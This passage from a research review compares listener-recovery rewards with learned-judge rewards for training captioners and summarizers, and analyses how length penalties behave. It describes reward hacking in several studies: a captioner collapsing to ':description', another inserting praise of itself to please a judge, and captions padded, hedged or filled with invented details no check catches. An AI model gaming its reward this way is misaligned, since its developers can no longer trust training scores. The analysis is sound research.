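The paper calls one cause of such gaps pragmatic drift, in which the speaker interprets a message differently than a person would. This can happen even when the wording is fluent and true. To isolate it, the researchers limited a speaker to captions that people had written for the target image, and trained the speaker together with a listener. When training changed only how the speaker chose captions, success was 88% with the listener and 92% with people. When training also changed the networks that both agents used to process images, success rose to 96% with the listener but fell to 88% with people.

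In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. A person could only guess which image it meant, but the listener picked the right one. The speaker and listener might have come to use the phrase for a yellow hat, or for a difference in brightness that a person wouldn't connect with hats. Because the caption is short and grammatical, a length penalty or grammar check would miss the problem, but a test with a held-out listener would catch it.

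## Captioning experiments that set a listener reward against a learned judge

The speakers in the "camping" and "Mike has a hat" examples were small captioning models, and their listeners only had to choose between two images. Two later papers compared much stronger captioners trained with a listener reward to captioners trained on a learned judge's scores. These seem to be the closest anyone has come to comparing the two kinds of reward directly. The listener reward produced captions that let a reader answer more questions, but it also made them about three times as long.

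### Questions about an image the listener can't see

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe images. It is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, and it has 3 billion parameters. The listener was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model that read the caption and answered multiple-choice questions about the image. The reward for a caption was the share of correct answers:

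R = (1/N) · (number of correct answers out of N)

For each of the N answers, the method picks a random question from those written for the image and shuffles the options, because the listener tends to favour certain positions. When N was 1, this position bias made the reward noisy, and the trained captioner averaged 47.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3 when N was 8.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote five questions for each image. Xing and colleagues kept a question only if a vision-language model could usually answer it with the image but not without it. If the listener can answer a question from its wording alone, any caption earns the reward. About 75,000 images had questions left after this filter. Training on questions that had failed the filter lowered the average score by 1.1 points.

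The listener's instructions were to answer strictly from the caption. The examples in its prompt included a fifth option, "Can not answer based on the caption", which can never be the right answer to a question that passed the filter. If the training questions had this option too, a caption that omitted a fact would earn no reward on a question about it, instead of the 25% expected from guessing among four options. By the coverage formula given earlier, the gain from including each fact would then be a third larger. The captioner would also benefit from guessing, since including a doubtful detail would have some chance of earning the reward and omitting it would have none.

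### Two judges with opposite effects on length

For comparison, Xing and colleagues replaced the listener with a judge that saw the image and the caption and rated the caption from 1 to 5. One judge was UnifiedReward-2.0-qwen-3b, a reward model for images and text. The other was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model the captioner started from. Both had instructions to assess how comprehensive, detailed and accurate the caption was.

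With UnifiedReward as the judge, the captions shrank until the model wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to the judge's training data, which included many short captions that mention only the main objects. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the captions became long and less relevant to the image. One caption for a chart of Republicans' views of Donald Trump got some figures wrong, then included praise for itself as "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image" and a claim that a text-only model could use it to answer a wide range of questions. A listener reward gives no credit for such a claim, because the listener has to answer the questions.

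In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) extended the method to video, using Qwen3-VL-4B as the captioner. Both papers report captioners' scores on Prism, a test in which a text-only model answers benchmark questions from the caption alone. The table gives average scores.

| Training reward | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| UnifiedReward as judge | 38.4 | not tested |
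| Captioner's base model as judge | 42.5 | 44.7 |
| Listener's accuracy | 48.3 | 47.5 |

On images, the listener reward brought the 3-billion-parameter captioner level with the untrained 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, which also scored 48.3.

But Prism has the same form as the listener reward, and its text-only model was a fine-tuned version of the training listener. The listener-trained captioner was therefore optimized for almost exactly what Prism measures, with almost the same model reading its captions. Its 5.8-point lead over the captioner trained with the better judge shows that the reward improved what it was designed to improve, but is weaker evidence that the captions were better for people.

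The judges were also weak baselines, since both were small and neither corrected for length. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was an ordinary vision-language model with a rating prompt, not a preference model trained on comparisons of captions. The score for UnifiedReward probably comes from a point in training before the captions collapsed, because the reader answered 54.9% of the questions in ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, from that captioner's text. That would hardly be possible from the string ":description".

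The judge runs are better evidence of how unpredictable a learned judge's length bias can be. Both runs used the same starting captioner, the same training algorithm and nearly the same rating prompt, but one shortened the captions to nothing and the other made them longer. Fein and colleagues found a similar split among text reward models.

Xing and colleagues also ran a less circular test. They used captions to train other vision-language models, which then answered questions with the images in view. Models trained on the new captions for the images in ShareGPT4V-1M averaged 58.7, against 56.7 for models trained on the dataset's own captions. For the images in DenseFusion-1M, the averages were 59.9 and 57.1. The new captions were evidently useful to models other than the training listener. However, the datasets' own captions didn't come from captioners trained with a judge, so this test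 can't show which reward is better.

### Captions that kept growing

In CapRL++, the full reward has three parts:

R = R_acc + α · R_format + β · R_len

R_acc is the listener's accuracy, and R_format rewards valid, chronological timestamps in video captions. R_len depends on the caption's length ℓ in tokens:

- R_len = 1 if ℓ is at most 2,048
- R_len = 1 − (ℓ − 2,048)/1,024 if ℓ is between 2,048 and 3,072
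- R_len = 0 if ℓ is above 3,072

The first 2,048 tokens therefore don't lower the reward. Each of the next 1,024 lowers it by β/1,024, and any tokens beyond that lower it no further. This term can stop a caption from growing without end, but it doesn't discourage padding in a caption of a few hundred tokens.

Yang and colleagues also trained a captioner without R_len. Its captions kept getting longer, and more than 30% of responses were cut off at the length limit. With R_len, caption length stabilized. The captions were shorter, scores on several video benchmarks were comparable, and generating captions during training was about 9% faster.

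They explain the growth as an attempt to cover more of the facts a question might concern, but also note that the longer captions contained a lot of redundant information. The comparable scores suggest that most of the text R_len prevented would not have helped the listener. So the listener reward alone didn't keep captions short, even when additional text was barely useful.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which may help explain why length kept growing for so little benefit. If seven captions in a group of eight earn 0.75 and the last earns 0.875 for one more correct answer, its advantage is 2.6, the same as if it had earned 1 and the others 0. Training can therefore keep favouring longer captions even if they are only slightly more likely to lead to that extra correct answer.

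### One hidden question per image

A captioner doesn't need many questions about each image to learn to include more facts. Xing and colleagues trained on 20,000 images with one, two or three questions per image, and Yang and colleagues trained on 10,000 videos with one, four or eight questions per video. The averages below cover five image benchmarks and three video benchmarks.

| Questions per image | Score | Questions per video | Score |
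|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.6 | No training | 39.7 |
| 1 | 48.0 | 1 | 45.2 |
| 2 | 48.5 | 4 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 48.5 | 8 | 46.5 |

With one question per image, the score rose by 7.4 points, and a second question added only 0.5.

A single question can make a caption more complete because the captioner doesn't see it. Each question is equally likely to concern a given fact whether the listener is tested on one question or three, so more questions make the reward less noisy without changing its average. Over thousands of images, the captioner can learn which kinds of facts tend to come up, such as the values in a chart or the colour of a coat.

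Even one hidden question at a time is therefore enough to create an incentive for coverage. The papers report scores for each number of questions but not caption lengths, so these runs don't show how much text the incentive produces. They also can't show how short the captions would have been if the captioner had seen the question, because it never did in any run.

The range of possible questions seems to matter more than the number per image. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used four vision-language models to write questions and a diversity measure to remove those that added little, leaving about ten per image. Qwen3-VL-2B, trained on 44,000 images with these questions, averaged 45.9 on four Prism benchmarks. It averaged 44.1 when trained with questions that a single model wrote using CapRL's method, and 43.3 without training. A wider range of questions rewards the captioner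 for describing parts of the image that one question writer might ignore.

### An independent check of the released captioner

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) tested Xing and colleagues' captioner, CapRL-3B, on three benchmarks. In CaptionQA, a text-only model answers questions from the caption, much as in the listener reward. DCScore measures whether a caption's individual statements are correct and complete. In CapArena, a judge model compares captions in pairs. The last column gives results for Ye and colleagues' captioner, trained from the same base model.

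| | Base model | CapRL-3B | BalCapRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean caption length | 131 | 403 | 175 |
| CaptionQA | 70.0 | 82.6 | 75.0 |
| DCScore | 43.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| CapArena | −34.0 | −50.6 | −3.8 |

CapRL-3B's captions were 3.1 times as long as the base model's and reduced the share of wrong answers on CaptionQA from 30.0% to 17.4%.

Xing and colleagues describe training this model on accuracy alone, with the usual KL penalty and no length term. The later CapRL++ paper includes R_len in its description of image training, and its image captioner is apparently the same model, since it has exactly the same scores as CapRL-3B on all 11 Prism benchmarks. The released model might therefore have had a length term. That would hardly matter here, because the captions average 403 words or tokens, far below the 2,048 tokens at which R_len begins to fall. The captions tripled in length with practically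 no utterance cost, despite the KL penalty.

Ye and colleagues attribute CapRL-3B's lower CapArena score to excessive length and poor fluency. But when Tang and colleagues ran CapArena with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, CapRL-3B scored 17.6 and the base model scored −6.9. Both papers found that CapRL-3B helps a listener answer questions. Because the CapArena results conflict, the lower score is weak evidence that the added text was padding, particularly since neither score comes from human readers.

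### How a reward for precision can shorten captions

Ye and colleagues designed BalCapRL to avoid the faults of rewarding usefulness alone. A language model splits each caption into short statements and calculates two scores. Precision is the share of the caption's statements that are correct and "pointable", meaning they describe something a person could point to in the image. Recall is the share of the statements in a reference caption that the new caption covers. A third score, the linguistic reward, measures clarity, fluency and coherence.

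The method controls length by masking the linguistic reward, which is set to zero unless the caption is between 0.5 and 2 times as long as the reference caption. Precision and recall still count outside this range. Ye and colleagues chose a mask over a gradual penalty so that the captioner could explore different lengths early in training.

Without any length control, the average caption length fell from the base model's 131 to 81. DCScore fell from 43.3 to 39.0, and CaptionQA rose only from 70.0 to 71.6. An upper limit alone didn't help: with a limit of three times the reference length, captions still averaged 80. Adding a lower limit of half the reference length prevented this shortening.

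Ye and colleagues suggest that the captioner was leaving out details to avoid mistakes. The definition of precision shows why this can pay. Suppose a caption has n statements and a precision of P. Adding a statement that has probability q of counting as correct changes the expected precision by

(q − P)/(n + 1)

If P is 0.9, a detail that is 80% likely to be correct lowers precision, even though most readers would probably want it. The same detail usually raises the expected listener reward, because someone may ask about it.

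Precision seems to be only part of the explanation. In another run, Ye and colleagues removed the linguistic reward, which also removed the length control because the mask acts only through that reward. The captioner still trained on precision and recall, yet caption length grew to 375. If the weights were otherwise the same, adding the linguistic reward reduced the length from 375 to 81. A short caption is easier to keep clear and coherent, so this reward and precision may together have outweighed recall. Each result comes from a single reported run, so this explanation is tentative.

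A reward for precision can also encourage padding, because a captioner can raise its average by adding statements that nobody could call false. When Ye and colleagues dropped the requirement that statements be pointable, captions averaged 240 but CaptionQA fell to 63.5, below the base model's score. A caption for a picture of three stone blocks commented on their "raw and natural beauty" and the "sense of calm and tranquility". Such remarks don't help a listener answer questions about the image, so they would not have raised a listener reward. This is an advantage over a grader that checks only whether each statement is true.

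### How much of the growth is content?

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, length alone did little to help captions answer more questions. When they raised the upper limit from two to five times the reference length, caption length grew from 203 to 355, but the CaptionQA score rose only from 75.3 to 75.5. The run without the linguistic reward reached a length of 375 and scored 76.3. CapRL-3B's captions were only slightly longer, at 403, but scored 82.6. CapRL-3B and Ye and colleagues' captioner were trained on different images, which may explain part of the gap, but CapRL-3B's listener reward evidently added many facts that the other long captions lacked.

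Some of CapRL-3B's text is still padding. Xing and colleagues include its eleven-section caption for a photograph of a couple on a garden bench. The caption describes the woman's green dress twice and spends two sections on the British flag behind the couple. It also hedges, describing the ground as "a brick or concrete sidewalk", the man as possibly a naval or air force officer, and a plant as possibly green onions or garlic chives. Such hedging makes sense if the reward penalizes a wrong guess no more than an omission, because a listener facing a multiple-choice question might find either alternative among the options.

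For video, Yang and colleagues measured recall and precision against reference descriptions on Dream-1K and on CaReBench, which tests actions and objects separately. They trained their captioner from Qwen3-VL-4B with the full reward, including R_len.

| | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after | Added statements supported (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4% | 45.4% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 67% |
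| CaReBench, actions | 23.9% | 40.6% | 81.5% | 70.5% | 59% |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9% | 54.8% | 80.3% | 70.6% | 62% |

The last column is based on the assumption that each supported statement corresponds to one fact in the reference, which makes the number of statements proportional to recall divided by precision. On Dream-1K, the captions contained about 37 statements for every 100 reference facts before training and 55 afterwards. About two thirds of the added statements (12 of 18) were supported.

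By this estimate, roughly 60% to 67% of the new statements matched content in the reference. The rest were not necessarily false, since Yang and colleagues attribute the lower precision partly to errors and hallucinations and partly to valid details that the references omit. The estimate could also be too low or too high because a repeated fact may count as a supported statement each time without raising recall.

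Two checks suggest that accuracy stayed about the same as image captions grew longer. Yang and colleagues report that factuality rose from 79.3 to 80.5 on one benchmark, while coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7. Tang and colleagues found that correctness fell slightly on a different set of images, from 67.8 to 66.9. If the share of wrong statements is constant, a caption three times as long contains about three times as many errors.

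Tang and colleagues also observed that correctness dropped late in training while the reward kept rising. They suggest that the captioner was inventing details that no question checked. To fix this, they added a correctness score to the reward for the listener's accuracy. In their ablation on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, training on correctness alone cut the Prism score from 50.2 to 40.5, while combining the two rewards raised it to 55.3. The combination also raised the correctness score on that benchmark from 82.3 to 83.1, so the captioner became more accurate without giving up useful facts.

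For a reader who might ask about anything in the image, most of the growth in caption length from 131 to 403 was probably content, with some repetition and guesswork. If a reader only wanted to know what the couple on the bench were wearing, most of it would be padding, added to cover more of the image. The growth that continued until captions hit the length limit is harder to justify for either reader, because much shorter captions did about as well on the video benchmarks.

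## Whether a cost on length repairs the listener reward

CapRL-3B's captions tripled in length under a reward that barely penalized tokens. The obvious remedy is to add an utterance cost, since even a saturated reward needs one to shorten text. Stöpler and colleagues tested this most directly by having the same speaker write summaries under two kinds of cost at several strengths.

### Summaries for a question-answering listener

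The speaker was T5-small, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters. The frozen listener was UnifiedQA, a version of T5 already trained on 17 question-answering datasets. The speaker saw the passage but not the question. Training lasted 240 steps of PPO on SQuAD 2.0, a set of passages with questions. For each kind of cost, Stöpler and colleagues tried five values of λ, the weight of the cost, with three random seeds each. The reward includes no cost at λ = 0 and doesn't depend on the listener's answer at λ = 1.

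With no cost on length (λ = 0), the listener's answers improved, but the summaries grew from about 50% of the passage's length to over 70%. A preliminary run ended up copying the whole passage. None of the main runs did, but this is only mildly reassuring, because they lasted just 240 steps and the limit of 200 tokens per summary made it impossible to copy longer passages in full. Some of the added length was repetition. One summary said in three consecutive sentences that a NASA orbiter began taking photographs in 2008, although the passage gave the year as 2009.

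The second column of the table shows what the length cost demands of a ten-token sentence when the passage has 150 tokens.

| λ | Word overlap the sentence must add | Listener ended below its starting score, length cost | Listener ended below its starting score, surprisal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | Yes | No |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | No amount is enough | Yes | Yes |

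A rough calculation shows why the length cost fails by the time λ reaches 0.5. Suppose the speaker can only copy sentences, and the answer is equally likely to be anywhere in the passage. Copying a fraction f of the passage then raises the expected overlap by f · (s − g), where s is the listener's score when the summary contains the answer and g is its score when it doesn't. The cost, in the same units, is f · λ/(1 − λ). Both are proportional to f, so the speaker should copy everything if s − g is greater than λ/(1 − λ) and nothing if it is smaller. At λ = 0.1 this threshold is 0.11, which s − g can easily exceed. At λ = 0.5 it is 1, the largest possible value of s − g, so copying can never increase the reward.

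The sample outputs look much like this. At λ = 0.5, the summary of the passage about the Moon was "(31 mi) above the Moon." A better writer could express a sentence in a third of its length and so incur a third of the length penalty, and real questions draw on some sentences more than others. A capable model would probably work with a wider range of penalties than T5-small did.

### Why the summaries became telegraphic

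As the length cost increased, the summaries lost function words such as "the" and "of" and packed in more content words. A test before training shows why. When Stöpler and colleagues removed stop words (the most common words in a language) from the passages, the listener answered only slightly worse. They interpreted this small loss as an incentive to stay grammatical even under a length cost, but it is one only if it outweighs the reward gained by shortening the summary. If stop words make up 40% of a summary half as long as its passage, removing them cuts the relative length by 0.2. At λ = 0.5, that cut raises the reward as much as 0.2 points of overlap would, which is much more than a slight loss.

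Other listeners tolerate missing words too. In *ShapeGlot* (Achlioptas, Fan and colleagues, 2019), a neural listener picked one of three chairs based on a person's written description. The researchers blanked out words, starting with those to which a similar listener paid the least attention. Blanking out up to half the words did not reduce accuracy much. The researchers did not test the blanked-out descriptions on people, who might also have chosen the right chair but taken longer.

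The surprisal cost, which is the text's negative log-probability, is designed to avoid this. Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.5 at some point in a sentence, and the noun after it has a probability of 0.05. Their combined surprisal is 0.69 + 3.00 = 3.69 nats. Without "the", the noun's probability might drop to perhaps 0.01, which gives a surprisal of 4.61 nats. Dropping the article therefore removes a token but raises the total surprisal by 0.92 nats. Under this cost, the summaries kept nearly the same share of function words, and the listener's score didn't fall below its starting value until λ reached 0.9.

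A surprisal cost should deter keyword stuffing and telegraphic text, because a language model finds a string of keywords hard to predict. It should do little about redundancy, because a sentence is easy to predict when the model has just read the same sentence. A cost per token deters redundancy but encourages telegraphic text, so a developer could combine the two. Neither cost ensures that a summary is true. With the surprisal cost at λ = 0.5, one fluent sentence stated that the orbiter "landed 50 kilometers (31 mi) above the Moon".

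### What a token is worth

The cost per token, c, sets how much the listener's success must rise to justify one more token. The listener's success can't determine c, because that success depends on what the text conveys and not on how much the reader's time is worth.

The time a reader would lose to a mistake gives a rough value for c. Suppose someone reads four words a second and would waste ten minutes by coming to the budget meeting on the wrong day. Another word takes a quarter of a second to read, so it is worth reading if it lowers the chance of a mistake by at least 0.25/600, or about 0.0004. If the message answers a quiz question that the reader could look up again in 20 seconds, the threshold is 0.25/20, or 0.0125, which is thirty times higher. In the earlier example with 100 facts and a hidden question, the speaker would state 34 facts at the lower value and only one at the higher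 (counting each token as a word), so no single value of c suits both readers.

This calculation measures success as a probability. If the reward is a log-probability, the same c trades length against mistakes at a rate that depends on the listener's starting probability. Raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 nats, the same as raising it from 0.5 to 1, but prevents far fewer mistakes. A speaker rewarded in nats will therefore use many tokens on content that the listener is still unlikely to recover.

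Some developers of reasoning models vary the length penalty by prompt. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on a correct but overlong answer by the share of attempts that solved the problem, so a problem the model solves a quarter of the time gets a quarter of the penalty. A listener reward could multiply its penalty by the share of sampled texts that the listener understood. This would adjust for how hard the content is to convey, but not for how much a mistake would matter. A text stating a drug dose would get the full penalty because a dose is easy to convey, even though a mistake could cause serious harm.

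### Fixed, relative, thresholded and success-conditional costs

The form of the cost matters as well as its size.

| Cost | Deduction | Padding it fails to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The same for every token | Padding that earns more than c per token |
| Relative | Depends on length compared with a source or with other responses | Padding in summaries of long sources |
| Thresholded | Nothing up to a limit, then rising | Anything under the limit |
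| Success-conditional | Applies only if the listener succeeded | Anything in a text that failed |

A relative length penalty adapts to the prompt without anyone having to judge the stakes. In Stöpler and colleagues' formula, the penalty per token is a tenth as large for a summary of a 1,500-token passage as for a summary of a 150-token passage. That suits a reader who wants an overview of the whole document, but not someone with one question about it. GR³ has no fixed standard for length. It compares each response with its group's average, so a response of average length loses the same share of its reward whether the average is 200 tokens or 2,000.

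A threshold is safest when the right length is known. Of the captioning rewards described earlier, CapRL++ did not penalize the first 2,048 tokens, which hardly constrains a caption, while BalCapRL based its limits on a reference caption for each image.

Length penalties that apply only when the listener succeeds, such as Vaduguru and colleagues' preference for the shortest description that worked, fit the listener reward best because they put success before brevity. The developer has to define success, which is simple when the listener picks an image but harder when it answers seven of ten questions correctly. The method also relies on the listener's judgement, so if a string of keywords fools the listener, it counts as a success and the penalty favours the shortest string that works.

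### Length penalties in reasoning training

Research on reasoning models gives another reason to make the length penalty depend on success. These models write long chains of steps before they answer, and developers want shorter chains. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles with a length reward devised by the Kimi models' developers. Among the responses to one puzzle, the shortest correct response gains up to 0.5 and the longest loses up to 0.5. Wrong responses can lose points for length but can't gain any for brevity. When they applied this reward from the first step, responses soon became very short and accuracy became unstable. Kimi's developers had applied it only later in training.

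Yuan and colleagues restricted the length term to correct responses more than 200 tokens longer than the shortest correct one, and applied it only while accuracy in the batch was within five points of its best so far.

| Training on logic puzzles | Accuracy | Mean tokens during training | Mean tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length term | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Kimi's length term, in a second stage | 82% | 1,477 | 763 |
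| Length term with all three conditions | 93% | 889 | 535 |

The gains were smaller on mathematics. In one of three setups, mean response length during training fell by 33% and accuracy rose by less than a point. Removing the 200-token allowance gave the shortest responses but lowered accuracy.

Other studies also report collapses. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), an explicit length penalty drove accuracy to zero at both strengths tried, while a fixed token budget with no penalty inside it kept training stable. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) blame GRPO's normalisation. When every response in a group is wrong, only the length term separates their rewards, and normalisation turns even a tiny penalty into full-sized advantages. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with a brevity bonus for correct answers. All three runs that also had a length term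 for wrong answers collapsed. In one of them, the term had a thirtieth of the bonus's weight, and accuracy still fell from 88.8% to 65.8%.

Those runs are weaker evidence than they seem. Accuracy also collapsed, to 59.6%, in one of the two runs without the extra term, while the other kept 84.4% accuracy and cut its length by 59%. The formula as printed also penalises longer wrong answers less, whereas the explanation assumes it penalises them more. The point about normalisation still holds, and it applies to listener rewards. If the listener misunderstands every text in a group, a fixed penalty on length gives the shortest text the largest advantage. High penalties probably had a similar effect in Chaabouni and colleagues' signalling game, which didn't use GRPO.

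Others think the length penalty does not itself cause collapse. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a very crude penalty, giving zero reward to any response over a length limit. Early in training, nearly half the prompts received zero reward on all 16 attempts. They normalised advantages over the whole batch instead of each group, discarded prompts on which every attempt received the same reward, and loosened a limit on updates to improbable tokens. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote over 70% less without losing accuracy. Collapse can therefore be avoided, partly by discarding prompts on which every attempt fails.

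A speaker faces less danger than these models do. Reasoning tokens help a model find the answer, so a model that writes too few of them never reaches solutions it could have found with more. A speaker usually has the content already and only has to express it, and a pretrained speaker with a pretrained listener will succeed often from the start. The failure at λ = 0.5 in the summary experiment probably had a different cause. According to the earlier calculation, a near-empty summary earned the highest score available, so the speaker was optimizing the score correctly. A lower λ would have helped, but delaying the length penalty until training was stable would not.

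A length penalty can also keep a reward for coverage from making responses ever longer, without causing their length to collapse. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three rewards for a model that answers questions about sound. Responses shrank almost to nothing with a reward for the outcome alone. They grew without limit with a rubric for the reasoning but no length penalty, and their length stayed steady with both the rubric and the penalty.

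### Charging a preference reward for length

If a cost does this much of the work, a developer could keep the preference reward and attach the cost to that. Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, did so for a small model that describes sounds. Their reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of captions and gave scores between 0 and 1. In their first experiments, the captioner mostly exploited it by writing longer captions, so the cap at 1 did not prevent length hacking. They then subtracted

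α · (1 − Lₑ/L) · max(0, L − Lₑ)

where L is the caption's length, Lₑ is an expected length of 13, and α is 0.4 for public data and 1.0 for the company's own. With α at 0.4, a caption of length 14 loses 0.03, one of 16 loses 0.23, and one of 20 loses 0.98, nearly the whole range of the reward. The penalty is gentle at first and then works almost like a hard limit.

Hegde and colleagues compared the trained captioner with the original. "Hard" clips are those on which the original captioner did badly.

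| Clips | Wins for the trained captioner, by the reward model | Wins, by people |
|---|---|---|
| Public, ordinary | 51.8% | 48.0% |
| Public, hard | 59.1% | 53.9% |
| Company's own, ordinary | 64.5% | 53.4% |
| Company's own, hard | 69.9% | 59.1% |

The penalty made a preference reward usable, and people preferred the result in three of the four sets. The reward model's scores still overstated the improvement by 4 to 11 points, so correcting for length did not make them reliable in other respects. A length threshold was also easy to set for this task, because a good caption of a short sound is nearly always about one sentence long. Good answers to most chat requests have no standard length.

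Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) address those open-ended requests in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*. They point out that a graded quality score has no boundary between success and failure, so there is no clear point at which brevity should start to count. A length penalty can then easily reverse a small difference in quality. Suppose one answer scores 0.80 with 300 tokens and a worse one scores 0.78 with 200. A penalty of 0.001 per token changes the scores to 0.50 and 0.58, so training favours the worse answer. If the scores were 1 for success and 0 for failure, the same penalty would give 0.70 and −0.20, and the better answer would still score higher.

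Applying GR³ to stored groups of responses reversed the sign of the advantage for 11.73% of responses with the original graded scores, and for 0.30% when the same scores were converted to pass or fail. Undoing the reversals during training recovered some of the quality that GR³ had lost.

The paper's own method, QGLAS, leaves the reward unchanged and computes the advantages from quality. It then takes the responses with above-average quality and adds a bonus to those that are shorter than the average for that set. The bonus is larger when the responses in that set have similar scores. The table gives averages over three benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, trained with the same Skywork reward model as in the earlier experiments.

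| Training | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 |
| Reward model alone | 32.0 | 4,207 |
| With GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 |
| With QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 |

This is the best evidence that a preference reward can include a length penalty without losing quality. However, the token counts include the model's hidden reasoning, so they don't show how much shorter the visible answers became. Language models also did much of the judging.

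### The advantage that remains

The listener reward keeps the advantage described earlier when both rewards include a length penalty. The penalty per token has to exceed b, the reward for each token of padding, and for the listener reward b is zero once the listener has understood the message. If a token of useful text earns v more than a token of padding, the penalty works between b and b + v. This range is equally wide for both rewards, but with a preference model a developer has to find b. The value of b can also differ between chat answers and mathematics, in which case one penalty can't work for both.

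QGLAS doesn't avoid this problem, because it trusts the quality score to decide which responses deserve a bonus. Take the four messages about the budget meeting, scored by a preference model that adds a fixed bonus per word. The plain message, at 12 words, has a below-average score and gets no bonus for brevity. The bonus goes to the 26-word message that states the new time twice. If a listener recovers the time from all four, they tie, and a success-conditional cost then favours the plain one. (QGLAS itself would do nothing here, since in a tie no response is above average.)

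The advantage is smaller when the listener can be asked about anything. Extra facts then continue to raise the reward, so b is no longer zero, and a score averaged over many questions again varies by degree.

Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty on a preference reward made a model more confident and less accurate. A listener reward based on accuracy could have the same problem. Suppose a speaker is only 60% sure that a meeting is on Thursday rather than Tuesday. The listener will guess Thursday whether the speaker says "Probably Thursday" or "Thursday", so the hedge doesn't increase the reward, and a length penalty would favor leaving it out.

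A reward based on log-probability treats the two versions differently. If the blunt version makes the listener 99% sure of Thursday, the expected reward is −1.85. If the hedged version makes it 60% sure, the expected reward is −0.67, and the difference would offset the length penalty on more than a hundred tokens at 0.01 each. Log-probability therefore gives the speaker a reason to admit doubt, but it lacks the clear line between success and failure that a length penalty needs and that accuracy provides.

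## Which experiments would settle the question

No study found so far trains the same assistant model on the same prompts, once with a preference reward and once with a listener-recovery reward, stops both runs equally far from the starting model, and measures padding separately from length. The captioning experiments compared both kinds of reward, but their judges were weak and they didn't measure how much of a caption a reader could do without. A decisive comparison needs four rewards, each tested with and without an utterance cost, and readers who took no part in training. Scoring padded answers without training any models would take far fewer resources and could be done first.

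### The closest experiment so far

In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained one speaker with several listener rewards and counted unnecessary words, but did not include a preference reward. The speaker, Molmo-7B-D, saw a photograph with a box around one object and described that object. The listener saw the photograph without the box and pointed to a spot.

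One listener was an ordinary copy of Molmo, and the other was a copy trained on eye-tracking data to predict where a person would look after hearing each word. The "final guess" reward depended only on where the listener pointed after hearing the whole description. The "any guess" reward counted a success if the listener picked the object at any point. The "progress" reward gave each word credit for moving the listener's guess closer to the object. People then heard the descriptions and clicked on the object.

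| Reward | Listener | Words | Success with people | Seconds to find the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15.4 | 75.2% | 8.2 |
| Final guess | Ordinary | 18.1 | 86.0% | 8.8 |
| Any guess | Ordinary | 24.4 | 85.0% | 11.3 |
| Any guess | Gaze | 9.5 | 80.0% | 7.0 |
| Progress | Ordinary | 4.4 | 73.9% | 5.0 |
| Progress | Gaze | 4.0 | 75.5% | 5.1 |
| Descriptions by people | None | 3.4 | 92.5% | 3.9 |

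The final-guess reward, which is the plain listener-recovery reward, added 2.7 words and raised success by nearly 11 points. In a sample of 50 descriptions, it also raised the number of unnecessary words from 13.4 to 15.0, so perhaps 60% of the added text was padding. But the same count found 3.3 unnecessary words in descriptions that averaged four words, so either the count was very strict or the sample was unusual. A safer method is to delete the words counted as unnecessary and check whether readers still find the object.

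The any-guess reward can't fall when the speaker adds words, because an early correct guess still counts. Descriptions grew to 24.4 words with the ordinary listener but shrank to 9.5 with the gaze listener. The gaze listener had learned from people's descriptions, which are short, so long ones may have made its guesses worse. The same reward formula had opposite effects with the two listeners, so a test with only one listener could easily mislead.

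Wright and Suhr also tried a reward that gave no credit to words after the first correct guess, apart from the marker that ends the description. With the ordinary listener, it led to two-word descriptions. They scored these descriptions by combining success and length into a distance from human performance. The distance was 0.99 with Qwen2.5-VL, a held-out listener, and 1.49 with people, compared with 1.41 for the untrained speaker in both cases. A speaker can therefore improve with a held-out model while getting worse with people, so the decisive experiment needs human readers too.

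### Four rewards on the same prompts

Each prompt would contain a document, such as a tenancy agreement, and a user's question about it. The model would write an answer for someone who hasn't read the document. The document supplies the content that the listener should recover from the answer, and a preference model can score the same answers, so every run could use the same prompts.

| Reward | Score for an answer u |
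|---|---|
| Preference | r(u), the preference model's score |
| Capped preference | σ(r(u) − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a plain, complete answer |
| Listener, known question | The probability that the listener gives to the correct answer to the user's question after reading u |
| Listener, hidden questions | The same probability, averaged over the user's question and follow-up questions that the speaker never sees |

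The last three rewards all lie between 0 and 1. If training with the known-question listener reward produces less padding than training with the capped preference reward, the cap alone can't explain the difference.

The follow-up questions should come from people who have read the user's question and want to know more. Questions about randomly chosen facts would exaggerate the incentive to cover more facts. The preference rewards should come from at least two models, one that favours long text and one that penalises it, because current models differ on this.

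The runs with an utterance cost would subtract the same amount from the reward for every token, and would test three such amounts. The three rewards with a cap should also get runs with GR³, the multiplicative correction that worked for preference rewards, so that the listener is compared with a strong baseline. With one preference model, this makes 19 configurations, or 57 runs with three random seeds per configuration.

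#### Matching the distance from the starting model

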